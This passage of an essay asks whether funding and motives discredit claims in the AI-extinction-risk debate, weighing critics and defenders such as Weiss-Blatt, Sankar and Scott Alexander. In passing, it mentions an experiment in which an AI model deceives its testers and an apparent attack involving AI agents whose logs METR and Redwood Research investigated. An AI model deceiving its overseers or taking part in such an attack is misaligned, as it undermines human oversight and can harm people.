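Weiss-Blatt doesn't always pass this test. She complains that a documentary about AI gave equal weight to Fei-Fei Li and Yudkowsky. She introduces Li as a pioneering computer scientist and Yudkowsky as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. She wants viewers to know about the worried speakers' funding and past statements, but doesn't mention that Li co-founded an AI start-up, World Labs. Weiss-Blatt also has a stake, since she has a newsletter and a forthcoming book about AI panic. Her donation figures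 may still be accurate, and anyone who wants to challenge them should check the grants.

Sankar does worse, because he helps run a company that sells AI while questioning the motives of people who want to restrain it. His comparison with Bankman-Fried would also discredit any cause that a criminal had once supported. O'Donovan and colleagues are much more careful, but their rule about political stakes applies to them too. They work in a department that studies science and society, and their paper recommends more public dialogue and more research on social risks, the sort of work such departments do. Readers who distrust AI Impacts because of its interest in extinction should be equally wary of the UCL team's interest in present harms.

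Scott Alexander's defence of the worried experts has a smaller inconsistency. He rejects attempts to attribute the companies' warnings to their profits, but he also mentions in Astral Codex Ten that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. If running a valuable AI company is a reason to doubt LeCun, it is also a reason to doubt Dario Amodei, because Anthropic is worth much more.

Alexander's better argument is that Amodei and Sam Altman worried about AI before they had a stake in it, so the stake can't have caused the worry. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology, and Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity ten months before he started OpenAI. By the same reasoning, LeCun's start-up can't explain his scepticism, which came first, although his earlier job at Meta still could.

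Motive is fair evidence when we have to take someone's word. If a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 20%, or at zero, without giving reasons, we can only rely on their judgement, so anything that might distort it is relevant. Motive also matters when deciding who should advise a senator or design a survey, because those people make many small choices that nobody else will see.

A conflict of interest matters much less once someone has given reasons that others can check. Biologists do not need to know who funds Eric Xing's laboratory to confirm or refute his account of how hard it is to make a deadly virus. Pointing to a funder does not refute a professor with an industry grant, or an experiment funded by Coefficient Giving in which an AI model deceives its testers.

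The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* shows how easily a search for motives can expand. It alleges a premeditated campaign behind the July letter from company staff, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. Its evidence against Page Hedley, who leads a non-profit that supported the letter, includes an Effective Altruism Forum account he has had since 2015 and a conference talk he gave in 2016. The article also treats METR and Redwood Research's 91-page investigation of the attack as groundwork for the campaign. The ties it describes are a good reason to have someone without such ties examine the agents' logs, but finding a mistake in the logs or the analysis would be a far better objection than pointing to a forum account.
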